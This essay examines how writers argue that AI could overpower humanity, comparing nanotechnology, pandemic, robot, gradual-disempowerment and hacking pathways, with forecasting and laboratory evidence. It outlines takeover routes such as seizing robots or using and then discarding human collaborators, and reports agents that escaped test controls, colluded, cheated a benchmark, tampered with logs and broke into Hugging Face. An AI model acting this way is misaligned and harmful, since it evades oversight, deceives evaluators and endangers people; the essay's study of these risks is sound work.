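The commenter who had proposed pandemics then suggested several ways an AI could secure its infrastructure first. It could persuade people to build data centres and power supplies that need almost no human upkeep, or wait for them to do so. It could wait until robots were common and seize them with a cyberattack. Or it could equip a group of human collaborators to do its work and dispose of them once it no longer needed them.

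Another participant thought that conventional robots would be enough if their planning and control were moderately better than they are now. Yudkowsky disagreed and wrote that existing robots controlled by a "moderately smart intelligence" could not rebuild the world economy after a collapse, but that one well-directed algae cell could.

The participant answered that an AI would have no reason to rebuild most of the economy, which mainly feeds, houses, transports and entertains people. The AI would only have to keep enough chips running until it could make new ones, and it could switch off most of its processes in the meantime. The participant admitted not knowing how fast data-centre hardware wears out, how many suitable chips exist, or how hard it is to keep a power station running. Nobody else in the exchange gave figures for these.

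The next reply, apparently also by Yudkowsky, narrowed the disagreement considerably. Its author expected that a true superintelligence, as opposed to a moderately smart AI, could use existing robots to restart the economy. If this is Yudkowsky's view, his denial applied only to weaker systems. In that case, the infrastructure argument shows that an AI would need more than a pandemic, but not that it would need nanotechnology. The participant concluded that an AI might act against humanity long before it could build anything like Drexler's machines.

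Nanotechnology adds speed, which leaves governments less time to respond. People in a separate forum discussion argued about whether an AI could use self-copying microfactories to become independent of human industry, and several thought the right policy depended on the answer.

One of them calculated that an AI that took over the world in 90 days would have to double its resources in less than a week. If ten equally rich power blocs could build such an AI and nine of them strictly regulated it, the AI in the tenth would start with a tenth of the resources it might otherwise have had. Growing tenfold takes a little over three doublings, so the regulations would delay the takeover by three or four weeks. The person who made the calculation did not believe that anything could grow so fast from present technology. But somebody who thinks such growth is possible has a good reason to tell policymakers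 about nanotechnology.

### The film-plot worry

Yudkowsky also objected to using a pandemic as the example because he thought listeners would picture a Hollywood film in which the heroes defeat the disease and hunt down the AI's hidden lair. He wanted them to understand that "in real life you just fall over dead".

His worry is reasonable. People know, at least in outline, what to do about a pandemic, so a listener given that example may decide that monitoring biology laboratories is enough to keep humanity safe. She has no such plan for nanobots, so they are more likely to convey that humans would be badly outmatched.

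Others in the discussion doubted that this advantage outweighed the drawbacks. The commenter who had suggested pandemics pointed out that nanomachines and "covalently bonded" bacteria also make some people think of films, and recommended having several scenarios ready, so that a listener who finds a way to beat one can hear another and doesn't fixate on any one.

The participant who favoured robots made a similar case. Some listeners would certainly conclude that humanity could defend itself against pandemics and robots, but a speaker could answer them with more scenarios of the same kind. The participant thought these listeners were a smaller problem than those who dismiss the main scenario as science fiction. They asked why a speaker should prefer a story of certain death that few people believe to one of likely death that many believe.

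The fewer than ten people who heard the pandemic scenario with the captive workforce found it more convincing than nanotechnology. That is weak evidence, but Yudkowsky offered less for the film-plot worry. However, he had by then been explaining these scenarios to audiences for at least fifteen years and may well have seen the mistake often.

### Software without hands

One defender under *For FAI* cited nanotechnology to answer the objection that an AI is only a program and will always need human help. The defender wrote that nanotechnology gave people an "obvious intuitive path to the apocalypse".

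Another commenter quoted a remark by the physicist John Cramer that explains why nanotechnology suits this purpose so well. Cramer wrote that it would reduce any manufacturing problem, from making a vaccine to building a starship out of the elements in sea water, to "essentially a software problem". If he is right, being software would hardly limit what an AI could build.

A critic in the same thread objected that the argument works equally well with God or the Devil in place of nanotechnology. The defender replied that there are compelling reasons not to expect God to steer the future, and that nanotechnology was more likely than not to be a major factor. So even as a teaching aid, the example depends on the audience thinking nanotechnology is reasonably likely.

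Yudkowsky and Soares also give several answers to the objection that don't involve nanotechnology, in *How will AIs be able to affect us if they're digital?* on the If Anyone Builds It website. An AI could pay, blackmail or trick people into helping it, or just ask them, much as some crime bosses have run their organisations from prison. When OpenAI withdrew its chatbot model GPT-4o, crowds of users demanded it back, although the model had not tried to organise them. Language models have planned a storytelling event and invited people to it, and one accidentally drew hundreds to a Halloween parade that didn't exist. A capable AI could also take control of robots, which Yudkowsky and Soares think are currently limited mainly by their software.

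The examples refute the claim that a program can't affect the physical world, and readers can check them. They are still very far from showing that a program could get people to run a chemical plant, since all it got them to do was turn up for a parade. Yudkowsky and Soares add that a superintelligence might need only "a couple of assistants with access to a biolab". The 2008 scenario begins the same way, but here they stop before the nanotechnology. Answering the hands objection doesn't require nanotechnology, so it is the weakest of the four reasons for citing nanotechnology.

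### Saying what they believe

leplen assumed that writers added nanotechnology to make the future sound more plausible. One commenter found this "unreasonably accusatory". In the commenter's view, Yudkowsky and others on LessWrong brought it up because they believed that it was possible and that an AI would be likely to build it. leplen answered that some of the texts openly say that a detailed example is less probable than a bare claim and that the details are there to make it feel more believable. Both can be true, since an author can choose an example for its effect on readers and also believe it.

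The commenter says Yudkowsky is confident that humans would lose to a superintelligence partly because of what he thinks molecular machines could do. If so, leaving nanotechnology out makes the case for AI risk less honest. Readers can't judge that part of his reasoning, and chemists can't correct it.

But authors can disclose the claim that readers will find hardest to believe without opening with it or making their case depend on it. Yudkowsky and Soares keep their detailed case for nanotechnology out of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (September 2025) and publish it in the online supplement. There they write that the most likely result of building a superintelligence is that it develops something at least as powerful as nanotechnology, "and then humanity just loses". They immediately add that this guess "isn't critical" to the book, because humanity would lose even if no such technology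 existed.

The takeover story in Part II of the book follows the same policy. Yudkowsky and Soares deliberately wrote it without giving the AI a general ability to build with atomic precision, whether with ribosomes or by mechanosynthesis. They now accept leplen's premise that an AI could take control without nanotechnology, though they still think it would probably have an overwhelming technological advantage.

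The story's ending is much less restrained. In Chapter 9 the superintelligence has artificial ribosomes and tiny molecular machines. It also uses the oceans as coolant, draws on the stars for energy and builds minds the size of stars. This would be an odd choice if the only aim were to persuade sceptical scientists. *Why did you write the ending in the way that you did?*, on the If Anyone Builds It website, explains the choice by calling the ending the authors' "actual best guess according to what’s physically possible".

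In Chapter 9, they admit that all the specific technologies are speculative "in a sense". They find it easier to predict that a superintelligence would come close to the physical limits than which technologies would get it there. They also say that it doesn't much matter how close it gets, and that the chapter is partly meant to show readers how much is at stake. This is the lower-bound argument again, with a guess at the upper limit added. A reader can reject all of Chapter 9 and still accept the takeover story, but the chapter's claims include some stranger than nanobots, which is a problem with readers who judge authors by their strangest claim.

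The book's policy demands have raised a similar question about candour. *More Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* contrasts people who want modest, politically acceptable measures with Yudkowsky and Soares, who think such measures would make very little difference. The reviewer advises those who believe in smaller steps to say so and work for them, while noting that they would support the larger demand. This advice applies less well to nanotechnology. An author who wants a drastic policy has to ask for it, but governments could adopt it without knowing which weapon the author expects an AI to use.

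Publishing the full case also lets readers check it, which a doubtful chemist cannot do in the same detail with a one-sentence mention of diamondoid bacteria. The supplement still describes proteins as held in shape mostly by "static cling", the comparison that the physicist criticised in 2023, but it now has a footnote explaining that strong covalent bonds link the protein's backbone and sometimes join its folds. Yudkowsky and Soares also say in the supplement that a gene with a 3% advantage would take 2,763 generations to spread through a million organisms, while the formula in their notes gives about 921. This error is easy to correct and does not harm the argument, since evolution is very slow on either figure.

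## The case for naming no pathway

Yudkowsky and Soares now say that humanity would lose to a superintelligence even if nothing like nanotechnology were possible. A speaker who believes this could stop naming weapons and argue only from general capability. On this view, an AI that is far better than people at reaching goals will reach its own to the detriment of people, whatever method it uses.

Soares made roughly this argument in the Clearer Thinking podcast episode *Will AI superintelligence kill us all?* (2025). He said that developers grow AIs instead of crafting them, so the AIs end up with drives that nobody intended. Very capable AIs would then use the world's resources for their own ends, and people would die "as a side effect". He then listed the questions that listeners usually start with. The last was "How would they kill us?", which he listed separately from whether AIs will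 get smarter and why they would want strange things.

### The chess comparison

The usual argument for naming no pathway is an analogy with chess. In the 2023 TIME article, Yudkowsky compared humanity's position to that of a ten-year-old playing Stockfish 15, a chess program far stronger than any human. A spectator can be nearly certain that the child will lose without being able to predict any of the program's moves.

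There is a good reason why the outcome is easier to predict than the moves. A spectator who could reliably predict the program's moves could play them himself, and would then be as strong as the program. The result depends mostly on the difference in strength, which chess players measure with ratings. If one player's rating is D points higher than the other's, the stronger player's expected score per game (a win counts 1 and a draw ½) is

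1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

Under the Elo formula, a chess player with a 400-point rating lead has an expected score of 0.91, and an 800-point lead raises it to 0.99. The formula doesn't include openings or tactics. So a listener who won't expect a defeat until somebody names the winning moves is asking for too much.

But the formula works for chess because players' ratings come from a long history of games. No such history exists for contests between humans and superintelligences, so D is unknown, and a formula like this one may not apply.

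Chess also has fixed rules and full information. Both players see the whole board, and neither can add a piece or switch the other off. Outside chess, hidden facts and luck give the weaker side more chances, which is why a poker champion loses many single hands to beginners. Looser rules could equally help the AI, since it might find actions that no human knew were possible, and nanotechnology is supposed to be an example.

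How much skill matters also depends on the game. A child who knows noughts and crosses can force a draw against any opponent, however intelligent. In chess the two sides start equal, but a grandmaster who starts without a queen can lose to a good club player. Humans would start with control of the power stations, factories and armies. Anyone who uses the comparison has to argue that taking over the world is more like chess than noughts and crosses, and that the humans' head start is too small to save them. That is hard to do without discussing specific routes.

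Finally, the rules of chess define losing. The chess comparison supports the prediction that the AI gets what it wants, but extinction follows only if human survival would interfere with that. Soares therefore needs his separate point about resources.

### A warning in 22 words

The best-known text that names no pathway is a one-sentence statement published on 30 May 2023 by the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco. It said that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The Center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists among the signatories the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, as well as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists. *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn* (Roose, 2023) reported that more than 350 people in the field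 had signed.

The organisers gave several reasons for keeping the statement short. Dan Hendrycks, the centre's director, said that a longer statement can bury its main message and that "people might object to small details" (Meyer, *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers*, 2023). He told Roose that the aim was to unite experts who might disagree about specific risks or remedies, and that a list of 30 policies would have diluted the message. The preamble, which was more than twice as long as the statement (DW, *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'*, 2023), added that people found it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks.

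These reasons differ from the chess argument. Hendrycks said that the signatories had different ideas about the means, not that the means were unknowable. The Columbia Journalism Review likewise attributed the statement's brevity to disagreement over what the threat might look like and how to stop it. Naming no pathway works well for building a coalition, because each signatory can have a different danger in mind. For the same reason, the 350 signatures are not evidence for any particular danger.

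The sentence attracted company leaders who had not signed an earlier appeal. In March 2023 more than 1,000 technologists had called for a six-month pause in training the largest models, but few people from the leading laboratories signed. Sam Altman of OpenAI complained that this letter lacked "technical nuance about where we need the pause", but he later signed the one-sentence statement, which had no technical nuance either. Meyer suspected that the lack of detail was much of the attraction, since the statement made the technology sound powerful without committing its makers to anything. But the March letter did not mention nanobots either, so the statement's lack of a policy demand probably explains the extra signatures better than its lack of a pathway does.

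In September 2023 Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, repeated the statement's warning in a speech to the European Parliament, as Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) recount in *AI going rogue?*, a review of academic papers on AI and extinction. A supporter commenting on the organisers' announcement, *Statement on AI Extinction*, thought the text's simplicity made it easier to build a broad coalition and keep the discussion on topic.

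But critics can evidently bring up science fiction even when a statement is brief and describes no scenario. In response to this one, the computational linguist Emily Bender wrote that people should worry about the real harms done in the name of AI and not about "Skynet", the AI that starts a nuclear war in the *Terminator* films.

### Karnofsky's argument from numbers

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, explained in more detail how humans could lose. In his 2022 essay *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, he summarises the usual argument, in which a superintelligence out-thinks everybody and invents overpowering weapons. He then argues that the danger doesn't depend on superintelligence. AIs with roughly human abilities could win because there would be so many of them.

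He asks what would happen if AIs fought humanity, leaving aside whether they would want to. He uses "defeat" to mean that they could kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone. His example assumes that around 2036 somebody builds an AI that can do anything a person can do working remotely from a computer. Training an AI takes far more computing power than running it, so the computers used to train the first one could run a great many copies.

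Suppose, for illustration, that training takes 10^30 operations and running one copy takes 10^14 operations a second. A year has about 3 × 10^7 seconds, so a copy uses about 3 × 10^21 operations in a year. The computation used for training could therefore run roughly 300 million copies for a year.

Karnofsky's own estimate is several hundred million copies, which is over 1,000 times the workforce of Intel or Google, over 100 times the US armed forces including reserves, and 5 to 10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could earn money to rent more hardware and find ways to run more copies on the same machines. He compares them to a huge population of skilled people on another planet who are trying to bring down civilisation over the internet.

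Karnofsky thinks that a population of AIs this large "would likely be able to find some way" to stop people from switching off its servers. In an appendix, he suggests that the AIs could recruit human allies to rent property, or make a company's servers look busy with ordinary work while using them for something else. From a safe base, they could build robots, break into military computers or develop biological weapons. He says that the appendix is speculative and offers these only as examples.

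The headcount argument is easier to dispute than the chess comparison, because a critic can challenge the cost of running a copy, or the date. But its conclusion depends mostly on two assumptions that the headcount doesn't support: that the copies would cooperate against humans, and that enough of them would escape being switched off. When Karnofsky says that they would find some way, he is again predicting the outcome without explaining how it would happen, as in the chess comparison, though here for hundreds of millions of AIs of ordinary ability rather than a single brilliant one.

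He didn't expect to avoid the science-fiction problem. He warned that the exercise would "feel wacky" to some readers, and he introduced the threat as the *Terminator* films without the time travel or the human victory.

### Losing control without a weapon

For more on what happens when people hand much of the economy to AIs, Karnofsky refers readers to *What failure looks like*, a 2019 essay by the AI researcher Paul Christiano. Christiano describes two ways people could lose control, and neither begins with a weapon. In one, people train AIs to pursue what they can measure, such as a fall in reported crime rather than in crime itself. The AIs get better at producing good figures, and people gradually lose the ability to steer by anything else. In the other, some AIs learn to seek influence because it helped them succeed in training. They behave well until a crisis, when many fail or defect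 together.

Jan Kulveit and colleagues went further in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), which describes how people could lose power without any AI plotting against them. They argue that economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well partly because they need people to work, pay taxes, fight and take part. As AIs take over those roles, the institutions have less reason to attend to what people want. Each step may look sensible to whoever takes it, because a firm or country that keeps humans in charge falls behind its rivals. The losses also reinforce one another, since people with less economic power have less political power to protect themselves.

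These are pathways in the sense that they have steps, but none of the steps requires a technology that a chemist would dispute. They also avoid the problem of who would keep the computers running, because people would already have built the automated power stations and factories for ordinary commercial reasons.

Slower scenarios make weaker warnings because they sound survivable. In the forum discussion about self-copying microfactories, one participant pointed out that slower scenarios give humanity time to see what is happening and change the rules. Another replied that AIs with superhuman powers of persuasion could prevent this. Neither Christiano's first story nor Kulveit's has to end in extinction, so anyone who predicts that everyone will die needs another argument.

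### The demand for a mechanism

The economist Tyler Cowen has pressed for an account of how the catastrophe would happen. *Tyler Cowen’s challenge to develop an ‘actual mathematical model’ for AI X-Risk* quotes him as saying that he had asked many well-informed people whether anyone had modelled "how the world is supposed to end". He said that people can judge many models of COVID and climate change and test them against data, but that, as far as he could tell, some 20 years of serious talk about AI risk had produced none.

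Cowen was equally unimpressed by a paper in which Hendrycks, shortly before organising the 22-word statement, argued that natural selection favours AIs over humans. Cowen's response, as *Can we make sense of AI Doom?* (2023) reports, had "Model this!" in its title, and he wrote that he did not understand why Hendrycks found the argument so convincing.

Cowen asked for a model, not a weapon, but his complaint applies most strongly to an argument that names no route. Such an argument is hard to check because no observation short of the catastrophe clearly counts for or against it. If an AI tries to escape and fails, a believer can say it was not yet capable enough, and if no AI tries, the believer can say the capable ones are waiting. A participant in the microfactory discussion suggested that anyone whose beliefs rule out no future observation should consider whether those beliefs are unfalsifiable.

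A threat with no named pathway is also hard to put a cost on. Risk assessors usually multiply the size of a loss by its probability. Forecasters can guess at the probability of extinction by unspecified means, but a finance ministry also needs to know how far a given measure would reduce that probability, and for that it needs some idea of the steps leading to extinction.

The right defence also depends on the route. Screening DNA orders would obstruct an AI that needs mail-order proteins, but not one that hijacks robots. In the same forum discussion, one participant thought that a very sudden takeover called for a pause in AI development, while a slower contest, in which a dictator gets help from a rogue AI, called for democracies to build their own AI weapons as fast as they could. A government that has heard only that AI might kill everyone has no way to choose between these opposite policies.

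Defenders can answer part of this by pointing to measures that work against every route, such as not building a superintelligence or following Yudkowsky's old advice to design an AI as if it will have absolute power. But such measures tend to be the most burdensome, and a government will want better evidence before it bans a technology than before it screens DNA orders.

Others think Cowen asked for the wrong kind of evidence. One commenter doubted that he would insist on a mathematical model before listening to defence experts about the chance of a war with China. The blogger Scott Alexander, in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, accused Cowen of reasoning that because nobody has any idea what AI will do, it will be fine. This is a fair objection to anyone who treats the absence of a model as reassurance, but it doesn't supply the model.

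A reply on LessWrong's copy of *Tyler Cowen's challenge* described a hypothetical forecaster who, long before humans existed, tried to predict whether the descendants of chimpanzee-like apes would wipe out the giant ground sloths. The apes lived on a different continent, and a sloth could crush one in a fight. With no trend in sloth deaths to extrapolate, the forecaster would have had to tell a speculative story in which the apes' descendants invent weapons.

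The example shows that a forecast can be correct even when no model supports it. It gives less support to the case for naming no pathway, because the forecaster ends up naming one. "Cleverer animals will win somehow" would also have been right, but it would have persuaded few people who knew that animals such as sloths survive without being clever.

### What a group of sceptics would accept

The best evidence on what doubters want comes from a Forecasting Research Institute project run in April and May 2023. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes it as an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. Eleven "concerned" participants had expertise in AI or AI safety. Of the eleven "sceptics", nine were superforecasters (generalists with excellent records on short-term predictions) and two were experts.

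The participants spent eight weeks reading, debating online and holding video calls. The median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median concerned participant 31. Before the eight weeks began, the researchers asked the sceptics to read Karnofsky's series *Most Important Century*. His essay on defeat is a sequel to that series.

Both groups forecast the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The researchers defined an existential catastrophe as extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

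| | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe by 2100, median at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| Existential catastrophe by 2100, median at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI kills over 60% of humanity within five years, before 2100 | 1% | 32% |
| AI better than humans at over 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| At least one of several very bad outcomes from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |

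The sceptics agreed that powerful AI was coming. Much of the disagreement was about what would follow, including whether killing every human would remain difficult even for an advanced AI. The concerned group's reasoning was similar to the chess comparison. They pointed out that less intelligent species have often gone extinct when a more intelligent one arrived, as large mammals did when humans reached new continents. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly.

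Most sceptics did not find theoretical arguments persuasive and distrusted those with many steps, but they said they would respond to real demonstrations of dangerous abilities. One of the most useful questions the participants found was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, or a similar group would conclude by 2030 that an AI could copy itself, gather resources and avoid being shut down. But Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that the answer would close only about 5% of the gap between a typical pair of opponents, from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

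This gives little support to either side of the nanotechnology dispute. A general argument that named no pathway did not persuade these readers, but the 2008 scenario is a theoretical argument with many steps, so there is little reason to think adding it would have helped. Still, some of the sceptics' most informative questions were about the development of lethal technologies, which suggests that the means mattered to them, provided that somebody could show the means being developed.

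The 1,000-year forecasts give the gradual stories more support. Over that much longer period, the groups nearly agreed when the researchers counted large falls in population or well-being as well as extinction.

The project was small, and the researchers had picked people who disagreed strongly, so the results are weak evidence of how common either view is. The forecasts also date from the spring of 2023. The Forecasting Research Institute's summary, *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, was posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, where one commenter suggested that the concerned group needed long arguments because they were predicting a break with history, whereas a sceptic could just point out that nothing like it had ever happened. Another commenter agreed but did not think this excused them, writing that long, complicated arguments about the future are usually wrong,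 and that an argument is probably not good enough if it fails to persuade people chosen for their good predictions.

### Science fiction or too vague

A speaker on AI risk can therefore expect critics to call her pathway science fiction if she names one and to call her vague if she doesn't.

Dropping nanotechnology doesn't solve the first problem. In *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in 2025, an AI spreads a dozen biological weapons through major cities, triggers them with a chemical spray, and has drones kill the survivors. A newsletter post also called *AI 2027* quoted the passage and said it was based more on "severe mental illness" than on evidence.

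The second problem is that a warning that names no pathway can seem vague. In September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, wrote on X that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. His post had more than 150 million views within two days. *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030* (Forlini, 2026) called it vague, and the technology journalist Taylor Lorenz accused Coxon of "vagueposting".

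However, they were not asking Coxon for a means of killing. Forlini asked for emails, screenshots, examples of leaders ignoring warnings, and laws or projects that the public could act on, none of which a paragraph about nanobots would have provided. She also thought his lack of detail might make it easier for other researchers to speak up, since they would not feel they had to prove everything first. A warning that is called "vague" may lack a mechanism, evidence or a remedy, so the speaker should find out which is missing before offering a scenario.

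| Critic | Target | Did it name a means? | Complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| leplen | Yudkowsky's scenarios | Yes, nanotechnology | Reads like "soft science fiction" to newcomers |
| The newsletter post *AI 2027* | The *AI 2027* scenario | Yes, biological weapons and drones | Out of touch with reality |
| Emily Bender | The 2023 statement | No | "Skynet" |
| Meyer | The 2023 statement | No | Commits its signatories to nothing |
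| Tyler Cowen | Two decades of writing on AI risk | Varies | No model to test |
| The forecasting sceptics | Theoretical arguments for AI risk | Varies | Too many untested steps |
| Forlini and Taylor Lorenz | Coxon's post | No | No evidence, and nothing to act on |
| Bareis and colleagues | 81 academic papers | Varies | Sounds like fiction, and nobody can test it |

The two complaints, then, mostly come from different people, and a speaker who knows her audience can prepare for the more likely one. Bareis and colleagues are the exception, since they make both. They open their review by remarking that hostile takeovers sound like the plots of science-fiction blockbusters, and later say that nobody can prove or disprove such futures, only judge how plausible they are. The two complaints are compatible, because a vivid scenario can still contain nothing that anyone can test.

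Their sample of peer-reviewed papers leaves out the blog posts and books where most of the nanotechnology dispute took place. But a speaker could not satisfy them just by adding a weapon to the argument or removing one. They want writers to spend less time on the worst possible outcome and more on how companies and governments are building AI into society now, because any future catastrophe would have to start from there.

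## The case for citing only pathways that can be tested now

Critics called Jacob Coxon's warning vague, and he admitted that he needed to get better at explaining how AI would end humanity. The Los Angeles Times' *How AI could put humanity at risk* (2026) quotes him saying it is "very difficult to convey specific scenarios". Some speakers avoid this difficulty by describing only dangers that researchers can measure in existing AI systems.

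People who would cite only testable pathways start with a test result, such as how often an AI completes a simulated attack on a computer network. They compare it with earlier AIs' results to find a trend, then ask what a person or an AI could do with that ability in a few years. Only the last step is speculative, so a doubtful listener can check the first two and reject the third without concluding that the speaker makes things up. Reliable speakers presumably cite published tests at least as often as unreliable ones do, so a cited test gives her no reason to trust the speaker less.

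The relevant abilities are mainly biology, hacking, persuasion and AI research. Researchers can measure an AI's persuasiveness by asking people their opinions before and after they talk to it. They can measure its skill at AI research by giving it tasks that take human researchers a known amount of time. That skill matters because AIs that help build better AIs could speed up progress in everything else.

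### Why biology and hacking come first

The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse* sorts eight weapons technologies by how soon AI could make them more dangerous. Biological weapons and cyberattacks are in the near-term group, because they depend heavily on software, can do great damage and are becoming easier to obtain. Autonomous drones, automated military command and faster weapons research come next. The long-term group contains nanoweapons, advanced nuclear arms and weapons in orbit. So someone who believes nanoweapons are possible can still have a reason to discuss the nearer-term threats first.

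Companies and governments have similar priorities. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, note that the leading AI developers and several public bodies regard biological risk from AI as one of the most important emerging risks to study. The American think tank RAND built a government preparedness exercise around a biological scenario, and Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026), in *Infinite Potential*, used it to propose practical measures including better disease surveillance, early warning systems and more intelligence work. An exercise about an unspecified weapon could hardly have produced the first two of these proposals.

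Newspapers have adopted much the same list. The Straits Times' *How runaway AI agents could pose an existential threat to humanity* covers bioterrorism, cyberattacks, disinformation and advanced weaponry. In October 2026 a commission of the medical journal The Lancet assessed 17 threats to human health and gave only nuclear war and the malicious use of AI "extinction potential" this century. According to Common Dreams' *'Malicious Use' of AI, Nuclear War Pose Extinction Threat to Humanity*, the commission's AI pathways include bioweapons, autonomous nuclear weapons, ransomware attacks on hospitals and banks, and loss of control to an AI that gets into financial networks or infrastructure.

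Most items on these lists are things people might do with AI. The Center on Long-Term Risk's report is about misuse, and the Straits Times' section on biology is about terrorists. An unfriendly AI would act for itself, so it may need different abilities, and governments would need different ways to stop it. A speaker who warns of an AI takeover but cites only evidence about terrorists is giving evidence for a different risk.

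### Beginners in a biology laboratory

People who call AI risk imaginary usually mean nobody has shown it happening. El Louadi (2025) calls the case for existential risk from AI a "speculative hypothesis" rather than a demonstrated probability. In biology, researchers have now tested part of the case in a laboratory.

Hong and colleagues recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked without guidance on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the best AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally screen for dangerous requests. The other 76 had only the internet. The staff who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from.

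The main measure was how many people completed all three of the core tasks.

| | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Core tasks: rate the researchers assumed in planning | 40.4% | 18.8% |
| Core tasks: rate that experts and superforecasters predicted | 27.0% | 12.0% |
| Core tasks: actual rate | 5.2% | 6.6% |
| Growing cells: all participants | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Growing cells: participants with full attendance records | 79.7% | 62.5% |

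Four people with AI and five without it completed the core tasks. This is no evidence that AI helped and only very weak evidence that it didn't. With so few successes, the data are compatible with AI having more than doubled the success rate or cut it by three-quarters. Hong and colleagues calculated that their trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success.

Hong and colleagues then pooled the results of all five tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

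This result is awkward for anyone who had warned that chatbots would turn beginners into virologists. AIs were already beating experts on written biology tests, and the forecasters expected the AI group to succeed more than twice as often as the other group. Still, a speaker who had cited that forecast could correct it within a year, whereas nobody can yet run a comparable trial on nanobots.

The trial also tested something easier than the real task. The researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some of the work and did not ask anyone to combine the steps into one project. But the AIs are now more than a year old, and a trained biologist might get much more out of them than a beginner did. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case. The result is also weak evidence about how dangerous an unfriendly AI would be, since such an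 AI could hire experts.

### A simulated attack on a company

Hacking is easier to test because the whole attack takes place on computers. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses "The Last Ones", a simulated attack on a company's network with 32 steps, from scouting the network to taking full control of it. AppSec Adventures' *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026), a blog summary of AISI's results, gives an estimate of 20 hours for a human to complete the attack.

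Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, was the first AI to complete the attack. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model. A newer version of Mythos Preview later succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts. It was also the first AI to complete a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI concluded that an AI's abilities can jump between versions of the same model, without a new release.

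Ten attempts are too few to measure the improvement precisely. Two equally good models that each succeed about half the time would still differ by at least three successes in about a quarter of such comparisons. The success on "Cooling Tower" is better evidence that the newer version had improved.

AISI's tests make it hard to dismiss AI hacking as science fiction, but the simulated company was an easy target. The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end* reports that it had no active defenders and no security monitoring, so the test left open how the AI would do against a better-protected network. Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos’s offensive capabilities and limits* reported, however, that the AI "can’t reliably execute autonomous attacks on hardened networks". A simulation with no defenders can't establish that,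 so whoever summarised the tests seems to have presented a gap in them as a reassuring result.

Criminals have also used AI against real targets. The Straits Times cites a case from Check Point Research, a cybersecurity group, in which an attacker gave tasks to AIs from two companies and left them to work out the steps. The attack hit nine Mexican government agencies and compromised about 400 million records. However, a human chose the targets, and the AIs acted on instructions.

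### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AIs broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, although nobody had told them to attack it. OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of several models in-house, with some safeguards reduced. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that the models got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet, then compromised parts of Hugging Face and of OpenAI's research systems. Most of the activity came from an unreleased research model.

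In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe spending a total of six days at OpenAI, which let them investigate as outsiders. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt for Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation.

About 1,200 agents (AIs that carry out tasks by themselves) were supposed to work separately but found a way to share a message board (Greenblatt, 2026). Within four hours they had a cheat that worked on every problem in the test, ExploitGym. They then spent days trying to get the test's scoring program to accept their cheats, and tried to tamper with its logs. noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* gives METR's figures of more than 70,000 messages and about 700 agents that took part in the attack.

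The agents apparently attacked Hugging Face for a test score. In July, Fortune (2026) reported that they were looking for answers in the company's datasets. According to METR's later reconstruction, they were mainly trying to learn how the scoring program worked. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account, said that the agent "wasn’t trying to break things" and had behaved fairly cautiously.

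Sceptics used to ask why a program would leave its box, or why it would do harm without malice. This incident is much stronger evidence against that complaint than a simulation is. These agents left their box to do better on a test. Their behaviour also bears on Karnofsky's argument from numbers, which depends on many AI copies cooperating and enough of them avoiding being switched off. Hundreds of agents did cooperate without permission, and OpenAI's controls failed to contain them. But they were cooperating to cheat, which is very different from cooperating against humanity.

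There have been other cases like it. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions, broke out of test environments or faked results. The number doesn't show how common such behaviour is, because nobody knows how many tasks agents completed without trouble.

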